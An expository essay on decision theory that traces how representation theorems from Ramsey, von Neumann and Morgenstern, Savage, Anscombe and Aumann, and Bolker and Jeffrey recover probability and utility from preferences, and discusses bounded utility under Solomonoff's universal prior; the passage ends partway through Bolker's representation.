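# Probability and Utility as a Joint Representation of Preference, and Bounded Utility under Algorithmic Priors

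## Preferences, expected utility and algorithmic priors: the basic ideas

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Under the standard theory, expected utility theory, the agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. The probabilities represent what the agent believes, and the values, called utilities, represent what it wants. Neither is directly observable, but the agent's behaviour shows how it ranks its options. Since the 1920s, decision theorists have worked on which beliefs and desires fit a given ranking, and how many other combinations would fit it equally well.

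Algorithmic information theory, a separate body of work, addresses where an agent's initial probabilities should come from. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed basing them on the lengths of computer programs, so that whatever a short program can produce starts out more probable. His proposal causes problems for utilities with no upper limit. It also depends on a choice of programming language, which can look a lot like a choice of values.

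### Preference, probability and utility

A preference relation ranks an agent's options in statements of the form "A is at least as good as B". The agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but not the other way round, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, such a relation is an ordering if it satisfies two axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

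Choice under uncertainty requires more structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example with two acts (take an umbrella on a walk, or leave it at home) and two states of the world that the walker does not control (rain or no rain). The act and the state together determine the outcome. Each state has a probability, which most decision theorists read as a degree of belief, although the formalism also allows objective chances. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it, not how much money or pleasure it contains.

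| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 for taking it, so the walker should take the umbrella.

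Changing the utilities from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, from wet to dry and encumbered to dry and free. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. What to do under uncertainty therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. With the original utilities, the steps from wet to encumbered and from encumbered to free were equal, but now the upper step is twice as large as the lower one.

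A positive affine transformation, which replaces every utility u with au + b where a is above zero, preserves the ranking of acts because it changes their expected utilities in the same way. For example, doubling the original utilities and adding 3 gives 3, 13 and 23, and the two acts then have expected utilities of 13 and 11, in the same order as before. Utility on this account resembles temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions that do not affect comparisons between differences.

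### What a representation theorem claims

The table went from numbers to a preference, and a representation theorem goes the other way. The existence part of the theorem is that if a preference relation meets stated axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent strictly prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. The uniqueness part concerns how many other pairs of functions fit the same preferences equally well.

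A representation can be easy to find and still be far from unique. Suppose we know only that a walker takes her umbrella. Her choice fits a probability of rain of 0.6 with utilities of 0 for leaving the umbrella when it rains, 5 for taking it, and 10 for leaving it when it stays dry. It also fits a probability of 0.75 with utilities of 2, 4 and 8, since leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, below the 4 for taking it. Preferences over more options narrow the set of representations that fit, by an amount that depends on which options the agent can rank and which axioms the ranking obeys.

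The best-known theorems differ in how far preferences determine probability and utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) have the agent rank lotteries with given probabilities, so preferences need only determine the utilities, which are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives a single probability function from preferences, but it requires strong assumptions about which acts exist. In the theory of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, preferences fix probability and utility only as a pair, so one can change if the other changes to compensate.

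Even the strongest uniqueness result in a representation theorem shows only that a description is unique among those of the expected-utility kind. The same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg all object that fitting a description does not amount to having the beliefs and desires in it. The theorems therefore do not establish whether an agent really has the probabilities they assign to it.

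### Bounded and unbounded utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Utility is automatically bounded when there are finitely many outcomes, as in the umbrella case. The distinction matters when outcomes can keep getting better or worse forever.

Suppose the outcomes are numbers of good years of life. One agent has utility n for n years, which is unbounded. Another has utility 1 − 2^-n, which is always below 1. Both prefer more years to fewer, so they make the same choices when there is no uncertainty. Now suppose each has ten certain years and is offered a gamble in which they lose all their years with some probability and otherwise win a much longer life. The first agent accepts any risk short of certain loss if the prize is large enough. The second refuses a risk of 1 in 1,024 however long the life on offer, because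 ten years already bring its utility within 1/1,024 of the upper bound.

As long as the probabilities stay fixed, whether a utility function is bounded depends on the preferences and not on the units, since a positive affine transformation keeps bounded functions bounded and unbounded functions unbounded. Boundedness matters when there are infinitely many possible worlds, because expected utility is then an infinite series. If no utility exceeds some number B in absolute value, the series converges to a value between −B and B, whatever the probabilities. Without a bound, it may not converge.

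### Programs, codes and complexity

Expected utility theory works with any probabilities the agent has. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before seeing any evidence, and an algorithmic prior is one derived from programs.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s on the machine's input tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. Measuring the length of programs requires choosing a particular universal machine, called the reference machine, much as counting lines of code requires choosing a programming language.

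If a fair coin determines each bit of the input, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n. These probabilities sum to at most 1 if the programs form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. The strings 0 and 01 do not, because after reading a 0, a machine has no way to determine whether the program is over. Any set of strings can be made prefix-free by encoding each string's length in front of it. One way is to write as many 1s as the string has bits, then a 0, then the string, so that 101 becomes 1110101.

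Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of a prefix-free code never sum to more than 1. Vitányi (2012) points out in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the prefix-free restriction is necessary, because without it the weights of all halting programs on a universal machine sum to infinity.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program with a counter can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Vitányi gives a bound which implies that the complexity of any million-bit string exceeds its length by at most about 40 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine but not on the string.

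### The universal prior

Let a finite string x code a world, meaning a full description of one way things could be. The universal prior m(x), or Solomonoff prior, is the total weight of all programs that print x:

m(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Equivalently, m(x) is the probability that the reference machine prints x and halts when coin tosses supply its input. Long programs count as well as short ones, but they cannot matter very much. Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which Vitányi restates, has it that m(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor, so the shortest program alone gives the right order of magnitude.

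For example, suppose a toy machine (far too simple to be universal) has four programs. Programs 0 and 110 print world A, 10 prints world B, and 111 runs forever without printing anything. Then m(A) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and m(B) = 1/4. The total is 7/8, because the remaining 1/8 is the weight of 111, which prints no world. A semimeasure is a weighting like this one, similar to a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1.

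No general method can tell which programs never finish, so we cannot simply remove them. Instead, we can run all programs in turn, a few steps of each at a time, and add 2^-|p| to the score of x whenever a program p halts with output x. In the toy case, the score of A reaches 5/8 and stays there. But someone who has watched 111 run for a million steps cannot rule out that it will print A at the next step and raise the score to 3/4. The scores never fall and they approach the true values, but nobody can tell at any stage how far away those values still are. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called lower semicomputable.

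Dividing every weight by the total (5/8 and 1/4 become 5/7 and 2/7) restores a proper probability distribution. If the same m weighs the worlds for every act, the division doesn't change how the acts rank, since it multiplies each expected utility by the same positive number. However, Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a program can still approach the normalised values, but no longer from below.

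A second version of the prior, usually written M, is defined over data sequences instead of finished worlds. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. The missing weight belongs to programs that print x and then nothing further, and it needs an interpretation because its size can depend on what the agent does. It is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to treat it as ignorance instead. On this reading, the semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, and the agent evaluates its prospects pessimistically over that set.

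### Dominance and the change of machine

The main reason for calling this prior universal is a property called dominance. One semimeasure dominates another if, for some constant c above zero, it gives every string at least c times the weight that the other gives it. The same constant has to work for all strings, as the definition in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes explicit. The universal prior m dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure P, with a constant of about 2^-K(P), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. If 20 bits are enough to specify P, then m gives each world at least roughly a millionth of the weight that P gives it. So if a computable theory gives a world some weight, an agent with this prior also gives it weight, reduced at most by a penalty for the theory's length.

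No prior that a program could compute has this property, and Hutter gives a short proof. He starts with any computable semimeasure P over the whole numbers and divides the numbers into blocks, with 2^(n−1) numbers in block n. The weights in a block cannot sum to more than 1, so P gives at least one number in block n a weight of at most 1/2^(n−1). A new distribution Q gives the number with the least weight in each block a weight of 1/(n(n+1)). Q is computable because P is, and its weights sum to 1. At the chosen number in block 20, Q exceeds P by a factor of more than 1,200. This factor grows without limit as n increases, so no constant multiple of P is at least as large as Q everywhere. A prior that dominates everything computable must therefore put more weight on some remote possibilities than any given computable distribution would.

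The invariance theorem limits how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose a prefix of k bits makes machine U imitate machine V. Putting this prefix in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U that is k bits longer. So the complexity of any string on U is at most k bits more than on V, and k does not depend on the string. This means that every world's weight under U's prior is at least 2^-k times its weight under V's prior.

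If k = 10, each world's weight on U is at least 1/1,024 of its weight on V. If V can also imitate U with a 10-bit prefix, the two weights differ by a factor of at most 1,024 either way. The odds between two worlds can change by more, up to a factor of 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, because one weight may rise while the other falls. Ten bits is a very small difference in program length, but even one bit can change a decision. In the umbrella problem the odds of rain are 3 to 2, and a one-bit change that halves them to 3 to 4 makes the walker leave the umbrella at home.

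How far does a preference relation determine the probabilities and utilities that represent it, and does it ever determine one without the other? If a probability and a utility function together represent the preferences, does every option still have an expected utility when there are infinitely many worlds and no bound on how good or bad they can be? And if the weights of those worlds come from programs, is the choice of reference machine a technical convention, or does it determine part of what the agent prefers?

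## Recovering probabilities and utilities from choices, 1926–1963

As the umbrella case showed, a single choice fits many combinations of belief and desire. We could work out an agent's probabilities from her utilities, or the reverse, but at the start we know neither. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, solved this problem in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926.

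### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey begins with an ethically neutral proposition. A proposition is ethically neutral for an agent, in a sense unrelated to morality, if she is indifferent between any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. For most people, how a coin lands is ethically neutral, but whether it rains is not. Suppose rain has probability 1/2, a day at the beach is worth 10 when it is dry and 2 when it rains, and a day at the museum is worth 5 either way. "Beach if it rains, museum if not" then has an expected utility of 3.5, while "museum if it rains, beach if not" has 7.5. She would pick the second bet, and an observer who assumed that she preferred the beach whatever the weather would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain is less likely than dry weather.

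With a neutral proposition, the same swap does test belief. Suppose an agent prefers a week at the sea to a day at home, and is offered two bets on a coin. One gives her the sea for heads and home for tails, and the other reverses the prizes. If she is indifferent between the bets, her degree of belief in heads, x, must be 1/2. The bets have expected utilities of x·u(sea) + (1 − x)·u(home) and x·u(home) + (1 − x)·u(sea), which are equal only if (2x − 1)(u(sea) − u(home)) = 0. Since she prefers the sea, the second factor isn't zero, so 2x − 1 = 0.

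Ramsey's definition already assumes that her degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out. An agent who believed heads to degree 0.4 and tails to degree 0.4 would also be indifferent between the two bets.

We can now use the coin to measure utilities. We assign the day at home a utility of 0 and the week at the sea a utility of 100. If she is indifferent between a certain weekend in the mountains and a coin toss between sea and home, the weekend has a utility of 50. If she is indifferent between a concert and a coin toss between mountains and home, the concert has a utility of 25. More generally, if she is indifferent between a coin toss over a and d and one over b and c, then u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), so the step from b to a is as large as the step from d to c. If there are enough outcomes, we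 can measure their utilities as finely as we like by repeating such comparisons.

The last stage is to read other probabilities off bets. Suppose she is indifferent between the concert for certain and a bet that brings the week at the sea if the mayor wins re-election and the day at home if he loses. Ramsey defines her degree of belief in the mayor's victory as

(u(certain prize) − u(losing prize)) / (u(winning prize) − u(losing prize)) = (25 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.25.

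A positive affine transformation of the utilities leaves this ratio unchanged. The mayor's victory doesn't have to be neutral, as long as the prizes include it. If she can't stand the mayor, the prize she gets if he wins is a week at the sea with him back in office, and we have to measure the utility of that combination.

We can infer conditional beliefs from choices between bets that differ only if a condition holds. Suppose she chooses between two offers that give the same prize if the mayor loses. If he wins, the first gives her the mountains, and the second gives her the sea if the city builds a tram and home if it doesn't. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in the tram given a victory is 50/100, and her degree of belief in both a victory and a tram should be 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

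The weak point of Ramsey's method is its reliance on a neutral proposition, because the method could not begin if an agent cared about everything. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott also describes Ramsey's representation theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a new theorem that does not need neutral propositions.

### Lotteries with known chances

Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the circularity by having the agent rank lotteries with stated probabilities, which leaves only the utilities to find. They published their book on game theory in 1944 and added the proof of their utility theorem in the 1947 edition.

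The theorem needs four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, requires that if M is better than L and worse than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The fourth, independence, requires that for every lottery N and every probability p above zero, L is at least as good as M exactly when "L with chance p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with chance p, otherwise N".

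The proof constructs the utility function. In the umbrella problem, it assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome (wet) and 1 to the best (dry and free). By continuity, there is a chance q at which the walker is indifferent between being dry but encumbered for certain and a lottery that makes her dry and free with chance q and wet otherwise. This q is the utility of being dry but encumbered. If q is 1/2, the three utilities are 0, 1/2 and 1, which are the values 0, 5 and 10 from the umbrella table divided by 10.

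By independence, every lottery is then as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. For example, a lottery might give a 0.4 chance of dry and free, 0.2 of encumbered and 0.4 of wet. Replacing "encumbered" with the equally good half-and-half lottery gives a 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 chance of the best outcome. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, because the only free choices were the numbers for the worst and best outcomes.

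Many people violate independence in an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a choice between a certain million and a gamble that pays five million with probability 0.10, one million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01, they take the certain million. Offered a choice between a 0.11 chance of one million and a 0.10 chance of five million, they take the chance of five million. The second choice is the first with a 0.89 chance of a million replaced by nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 0.11 chance of one million too.

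### Savage's acts and postulates

Most real choices come without stated probabilities. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function from states to consequences, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. In Savage's example, you have five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

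| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

You might not know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet. Savage handles this by including the answer in each state's description, which gives four states instead of two. All uncertainty is then about which state is true.

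He places seven postulates on preferences between acts:

- **P1.** Preference is complete and transitive.
- **P2.** If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are.
- **P3.** The agent ranks two consequences the same way given any event, unless it treats the event as virtually impossible.
- **P4.** Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
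- **P5.** The agent isn't indifferent between all consequences.
- **P6.** If one act is better than another, the states can be split into finitely many events so small that changing either act on any one of them, to any consequence at all, leaves the preference in place.
- **P7.** If an act is no better than any of the consequences another act might bring, it is no better than that other act, and likewise with "no worse" in place of "no better".

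P2 comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would, so he should buy it without waiting to find out. P2 also gives a meaning to preference "given" an event. To compare two acts given rain, we change them so that they agree whenever it is dry, and see which one the agent prefers. P2 guarantees that it doesn't matter how we make them agree.

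### From bets to numbers

Savage begins the proof by ranking events from less to more likely. He imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white egg. We ask her to name one of them and promise her a dollar if it turns out to be good. Either way, we replace both eggs with two that are certainly good. She then has no stake in the eggs themselves, so if she names the brown one, she must think it more likely to be good. By P4, she would name the same egg for a penny. Savage admits that a person might not bother to think carefully for a penny, but he sets this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

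P1 to P5 imply that this ranking of events behaves as a ranking by probability should. It is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below the impossible one. If B is no more likely than C, and D overlaps neither, then "B or D" is no more likely than "C or D". The ranking does not yet give events numerical probabilities.

Savage needs a further assumption to derive numerical probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought his own axiom, P6, was easier to accept. For example, if you would rather stake a prize on C than on B, you can toss a coin, not necessarily a fair one, so many times that adding any one sequence of heads and tails to B would not change your preference.

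Suppose, for simplicity, that the coin is fair. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. An agent who finds rain more likely than any 614 of them together, but less likely than any 615, must give rain a probability between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, that is, between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range further. In the general proof, Savage divides the states into n nearly equally likely events, finds the largest number of them that together are no more likely than B, and divides that number by n. The probability of B is the limit of this fraction as n grows.

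P6 requires infinitely many states, and under it any event with positive probability has parts with every smaller probability. The universal prior gives each world positive probability, so an agent with that prior violates P6 if the worlds are the states. It could satisfy P6 if the states also included the results of something like an endless series of coin tosses. Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that the probability of an event made up of finitely many separate parts is the sum of their probabilities. He did not require the same for infinitely many parts because he knew of no argument that violating this rule would be unreasonable.

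Savage constructs the utility function last. He first proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same finite set of consequences with the same probabilities. We can therefore treat such acts as lotteries, except that the probabilities come from the agent's preferences. He then derives versions of independence and continuity from his postulates and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to obtain utility.

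P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. To show that it is not redundant, Savage describes an agent for whom the utility of consequences can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This agent values an act at its expected utility plus the probability that its consequence has utility arbitrarily close to 1. That probability is zero for acts with finitely many possible consequences, so among those acts the agent maximizes expected utility. But when an act g has infinitely many possible consequences, the agent can prefer an act f to every one of them and still prefer g to f. P7 rules this out. Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that P7 and the other postulates together also imply that utility is bounded.

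If preferences satisfy Savage's postulates P1 to P7, there is exactly one finitely additive probability function P on events for which some utility function U on consequences ranks all acts by expected utility. Any other utility function that does so with P has the form aU + b, with a above zero. The uniqueness of P depends on U taking only a consequence as its input, not the state in which the agent receives it.

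### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) simplified the proof by reintroducing known probabilities. Their agent faces two kinds of uncertainty, one like a horse race, with no stated probabilities, and one like a roulette wheel, with known probabilities. An act assigns to each state a lottery over prizes instead of a single consequence. For example, a ticket might give its holder one roulette lottery if one horse wins and a different lottery if another does.

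The wheel replaces Savage's long series of coin tosses. Suppose a ticket pays the best prize if a certain horse wins and the worst prize otherwise, while a spin of the wheel pays the best prize with a known chance of 0.3 and the worst prize otherwise. If an agent is indifferent between the ticket and the spin, her probability that the horse wins is 0.3. A finite number of states is enough because the wheel can produce any chance.

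The axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to acts, with two additions. The first is that the agent isn't indifferent between all acts. The second is monotonicity, which requires that if, in every state, f gives a lottery at least as good as the one g gives, then f is at least as good as g. We compare two lotteries by comparing the acts that give them in every state.

Monotonicity lets us recover the probabilities. Without it, the other axioms imply only that the value of an act is a sum of separate numbers, one for the lottery in each state. Suppose there are two states, rain and dry, and three prizes. Replacing the worst prize with the best adds 6 to the value of an act in the rain state and 4 in the dry state. If replacing the worst prize with the middle one adds 3 in the rain state, half the full amount, monotonicity ensures that it adds 2 in the dry state, also half.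 A single utility scale of 0, 1/2 and 1 then works for both states. Dividing the remaining factors, 6 and 4, by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

This proof is much shorter than Savage's, but it assumes that the agent accepts some probabilities as given and agrees with everyone else about them. Savage wanted to explain that kind of agreement, so he could not assume it.

### What keeps belief apart from value

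Each of these methods for finding probabilities must keep the agent's feelings about an event from affecting its apparent likelihood. Ramsey uses a neutral proposition, and Savage replaces the eggs. In the formal theories, this depends on two assumptions, one about which acts exist and one about how the agent ranks them.

The first assumption is that there are constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. Savage defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the constant acts that yield them. The second assumption is that preference is state-independent, meaning that the agent ranks consequences in the same order in every state. Savage's postulate P3 requires this, and monotonicity plays the same role for Anscombe and Aumann.

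Savage saw that P3 can look false. Suppose a person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replied that buying the suit is an act, and that its consequences are things such as a refreshing swim with friends, not owning the suit. A consequence of buying the racket might be sitting on a beach without shade, fiddling with it while the others swim. He thought the value of such consequences doesn't depend on where the picnic is.

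But the more a consequence includes, the harder it is to imagine it occurring in every state. The constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" must give the agent that swim even in states where the picnic is miles from any water. No one can perform that act, yet Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences about it. Jeffrey's theory avoids constant acts by having the agent rank propositions.

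Savage's own account of practical decisions adds a further difficulty. Nobody can plan a whole life in a single decision, so people analyse "small worlds" that leave most of it out. In his example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. We might treat the convertible as a definite consequence, but its value to Jones depends on whether he gets his long vacation somewhere warm. A consequence in a small world is really an act in a larger one. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all seven postulates but may not yield the same probabilities as the larger world. So even when the postulates hold, the probabilities they determine can depend on what we chose to count as a consequence.

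State-independent preference is also weaker than state-independent utility. P3 requires consequences to have the same order in every state, but the theorem also measures their utility on the same scale in every state. Aumann questioned this step in a 1971 letter to Savage.

### Does a representation reveal beliefs?

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, discusses the objection that a person's choices can fit a description without the person having the beliefs it attributes to them. For example, Savage's method might assign a walker probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, when his degree of belief in any event is the square of the assigned probability, so 0.36 and 0.16. If he weights each outcome by the square root of his degree of belief, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. He therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser,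 although his degrees of belief don't sum to 1.

Easwaran's second complaint is about what expected utility theory is for. On the orthodox view, which he finds in Savage and Jeffrey, preferences are basic, and probabilities and utilities are constructed mathematically from them. Then no one could fail to follow the advice to "maximise expected utility", because if your preferences don't match the calculation, we were using the wrong numbers for you. One could try to work out the numbers from the coherent part of your preferences and use them to correct the rest. Easwaran doubts that this part will always be enough to determine the numbers, and he sees no obvious reason why the other preferences should be corrected to fit it.

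Easwaran also thinks that beliefs should be judged by their truth before they are judged by the actions they lead to. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because this brings them closer to the truth, an argument that doesn't mention choice. Easwaran would like to start from probabilities justified in this way and explain why preferences should follow them. He rejects the old long-run explanation, which is that over many independent choices the total utility is very likely to be close to the total expected utility. A good series of choices can contain bad ones, and a finite series never makes the outcome certain, so we would still need a rule for weighing likely gains against unlikely losses.

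His own method begins with probabilities and utilities and builds up preferences in stages. At first the agent must prefer one act to another only when the first dominates the second. Indifference then extends these preferences. If the agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, the agent ought to prefer A to C. For example, let A pay 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and let C pay 9 on tails and nothing on heads. Neither dominates the other. But if heads and tails are equally likely, the agent should be indifferent between C and an act B that pays 9 on heads and nothing on tails. Since A dominates B, the agent ought to prefer A to C.

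Easwaran checks at each stage that no new requirement contradicts an earlier one. His theory therefore derives the consistency of preferences, which a representation theorem assumes. With some natural further assumptions, he recovers all the preferences of classical expected utility theory and some others, including some in cases with unbounded utility, though some pairs of acts remain unranked. Someone who wants to allow for Allais's choices can change one stage without starting again. Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view, and his method can't answer Ramsey's original question because it takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given.

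Those who define belief by choice can reply that the squared degrees of belief in the walker's case don't describe anything. Savage considers the suggestion that we find out what people believe by asking them. He replies that a state of mind that shows itself only in answers to such questions is irrelevant to a theory of decision, and that if it also shows itself in other behaviour, we can test for it there. He adds that we should judge his concept of probability by what it contributes to that theory, and only secondarily by how well it fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Ramsey had moved in the same direction by 1929. His note *Probability and Partial Belief* gives up his earlier essay's psychological reading of probability and treats probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

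Savage also answers the complaint about advice by treating the postulates as rules for checking one's own decisions, much as logic is used to check one's beliefs. Someone who notices that she prefers f to g, g to h and h to f has something to correct, and showing this doesn't require assigning her any probabilities. The norm applies to her preferences, and the expected utility formula helps her work out complicated preferences from simple ones.

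This is a good answer for a person examining her own choices, but it is less convincing as an account of what someone else believes, because most of the choices it relies on never take place. Savage gives the example of a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can no longer find out how he ranks the other two, because any further offer would be a shower or a beer on top of a swim. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. This works only for options an experimenter can provide, which excludes constant acts that nobody could perform. For those we have to ask the person what she would choose. Savage considers this the right method for someone checking her own consistency, but using it to infer another person's beliefs restores much of the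 reliance on verbal reports that he had wanted to avoid.

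## Preferences over propositions: probability and utility fixed only as a pair, from 1965

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey had the agent rank propositions instead, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the umbrella". She prefers A to B if she would rather A were true. The desirability V(A) is the expected utility of the world given that A is true, so it measures how welcome the news of A would be. Such a ranking contains less information than Savage's and usually leaves both the probabilities and the utilities partly undetermined.

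### Why rank propositions

Savage treated a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence with a value of its own. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown. How much a person wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. If she gives cramp a chance of 0.1, and a swim is worth −20 with cramp and 10 without, its value is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The −20 is itself an average over the cases where she drowns and the cases where she doesn't. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might have a value that doesn't depend on belief, but he still wants a theory that doesn't assume a distinction between prospects and outcomes.

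Jeffrey's other reason concerns cause and effect. Savage's theory includes an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. No coin can do this, so a person ranking the act has to imagine a world with different causal laws. Jeffrey's agent only has to consider "fine weather or rain", with the probabilities she already gives to each. He thought this was the main advantage of his theory.

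*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey's approach on similar grounds. It argues that a theory should cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about her own choices, and shouldn't require her to rank anything she is certain is false. Savage's theory fails the second requirement because it has her rank acts such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains. The first requirement is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they do make sense and that deliberation often needs them.

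### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's model in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

His first assumptions are about which propositions there are. If A and B are in the collection, so are "not A" and "A or B". The collection also contains the disjunction of any set of its mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite set. It is atomless, meaning we can always split a proposition into narrower ones, as we split the swim by cramp and then by drowning, so no proposition describes exactly one world. The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction, which is true in no world.

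A person's ranking of propositions must be complete and transitive. Nobody has an opinion about every pair of propositions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, due to Jeffrey, that her preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that she could fill in the gaps without contradicting herself.

Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Suppose a series of propositions, each narrower than the one before, converges to A. If A ranks strictly between two other propositions, then from some point on, every member of the series also ranks strictly between them. The same holds if the series converges to A through ever broader propositions.

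The averaging axiom applies to any two propositions A and B that can't both be true. If A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either. This resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but requires much less, because independence covers mixtures with any chances, while "A or B" mixes A and B only in proportion to the probabilities the agent already gives them.

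The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. We join each to a third proposition, incompatible with both, and see whether the agent is still indifferent. Suppose A and B have desirability 5, and C has desirability 10 and probability 0.1, no two of which can be true together. If A and B both have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10)/0.3, or about 6.7. But if B's probability is only 0.1, "B or C" is worth 7.5, because B lowers the average less than A does. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use, as long as its desirability differs from that of A and B.

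Broome finds this explanation unsatisfactory because it assumes the expected utility formula, which the axiom is supposed to help prove. He adds that Savage's P4, the postulate that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event the agent would stake it on, has the same defect.

### Two measures and the changes they allow

Bolker proved that preferences which satisfy these axioms have a representation by a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B are incompatible, then

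V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

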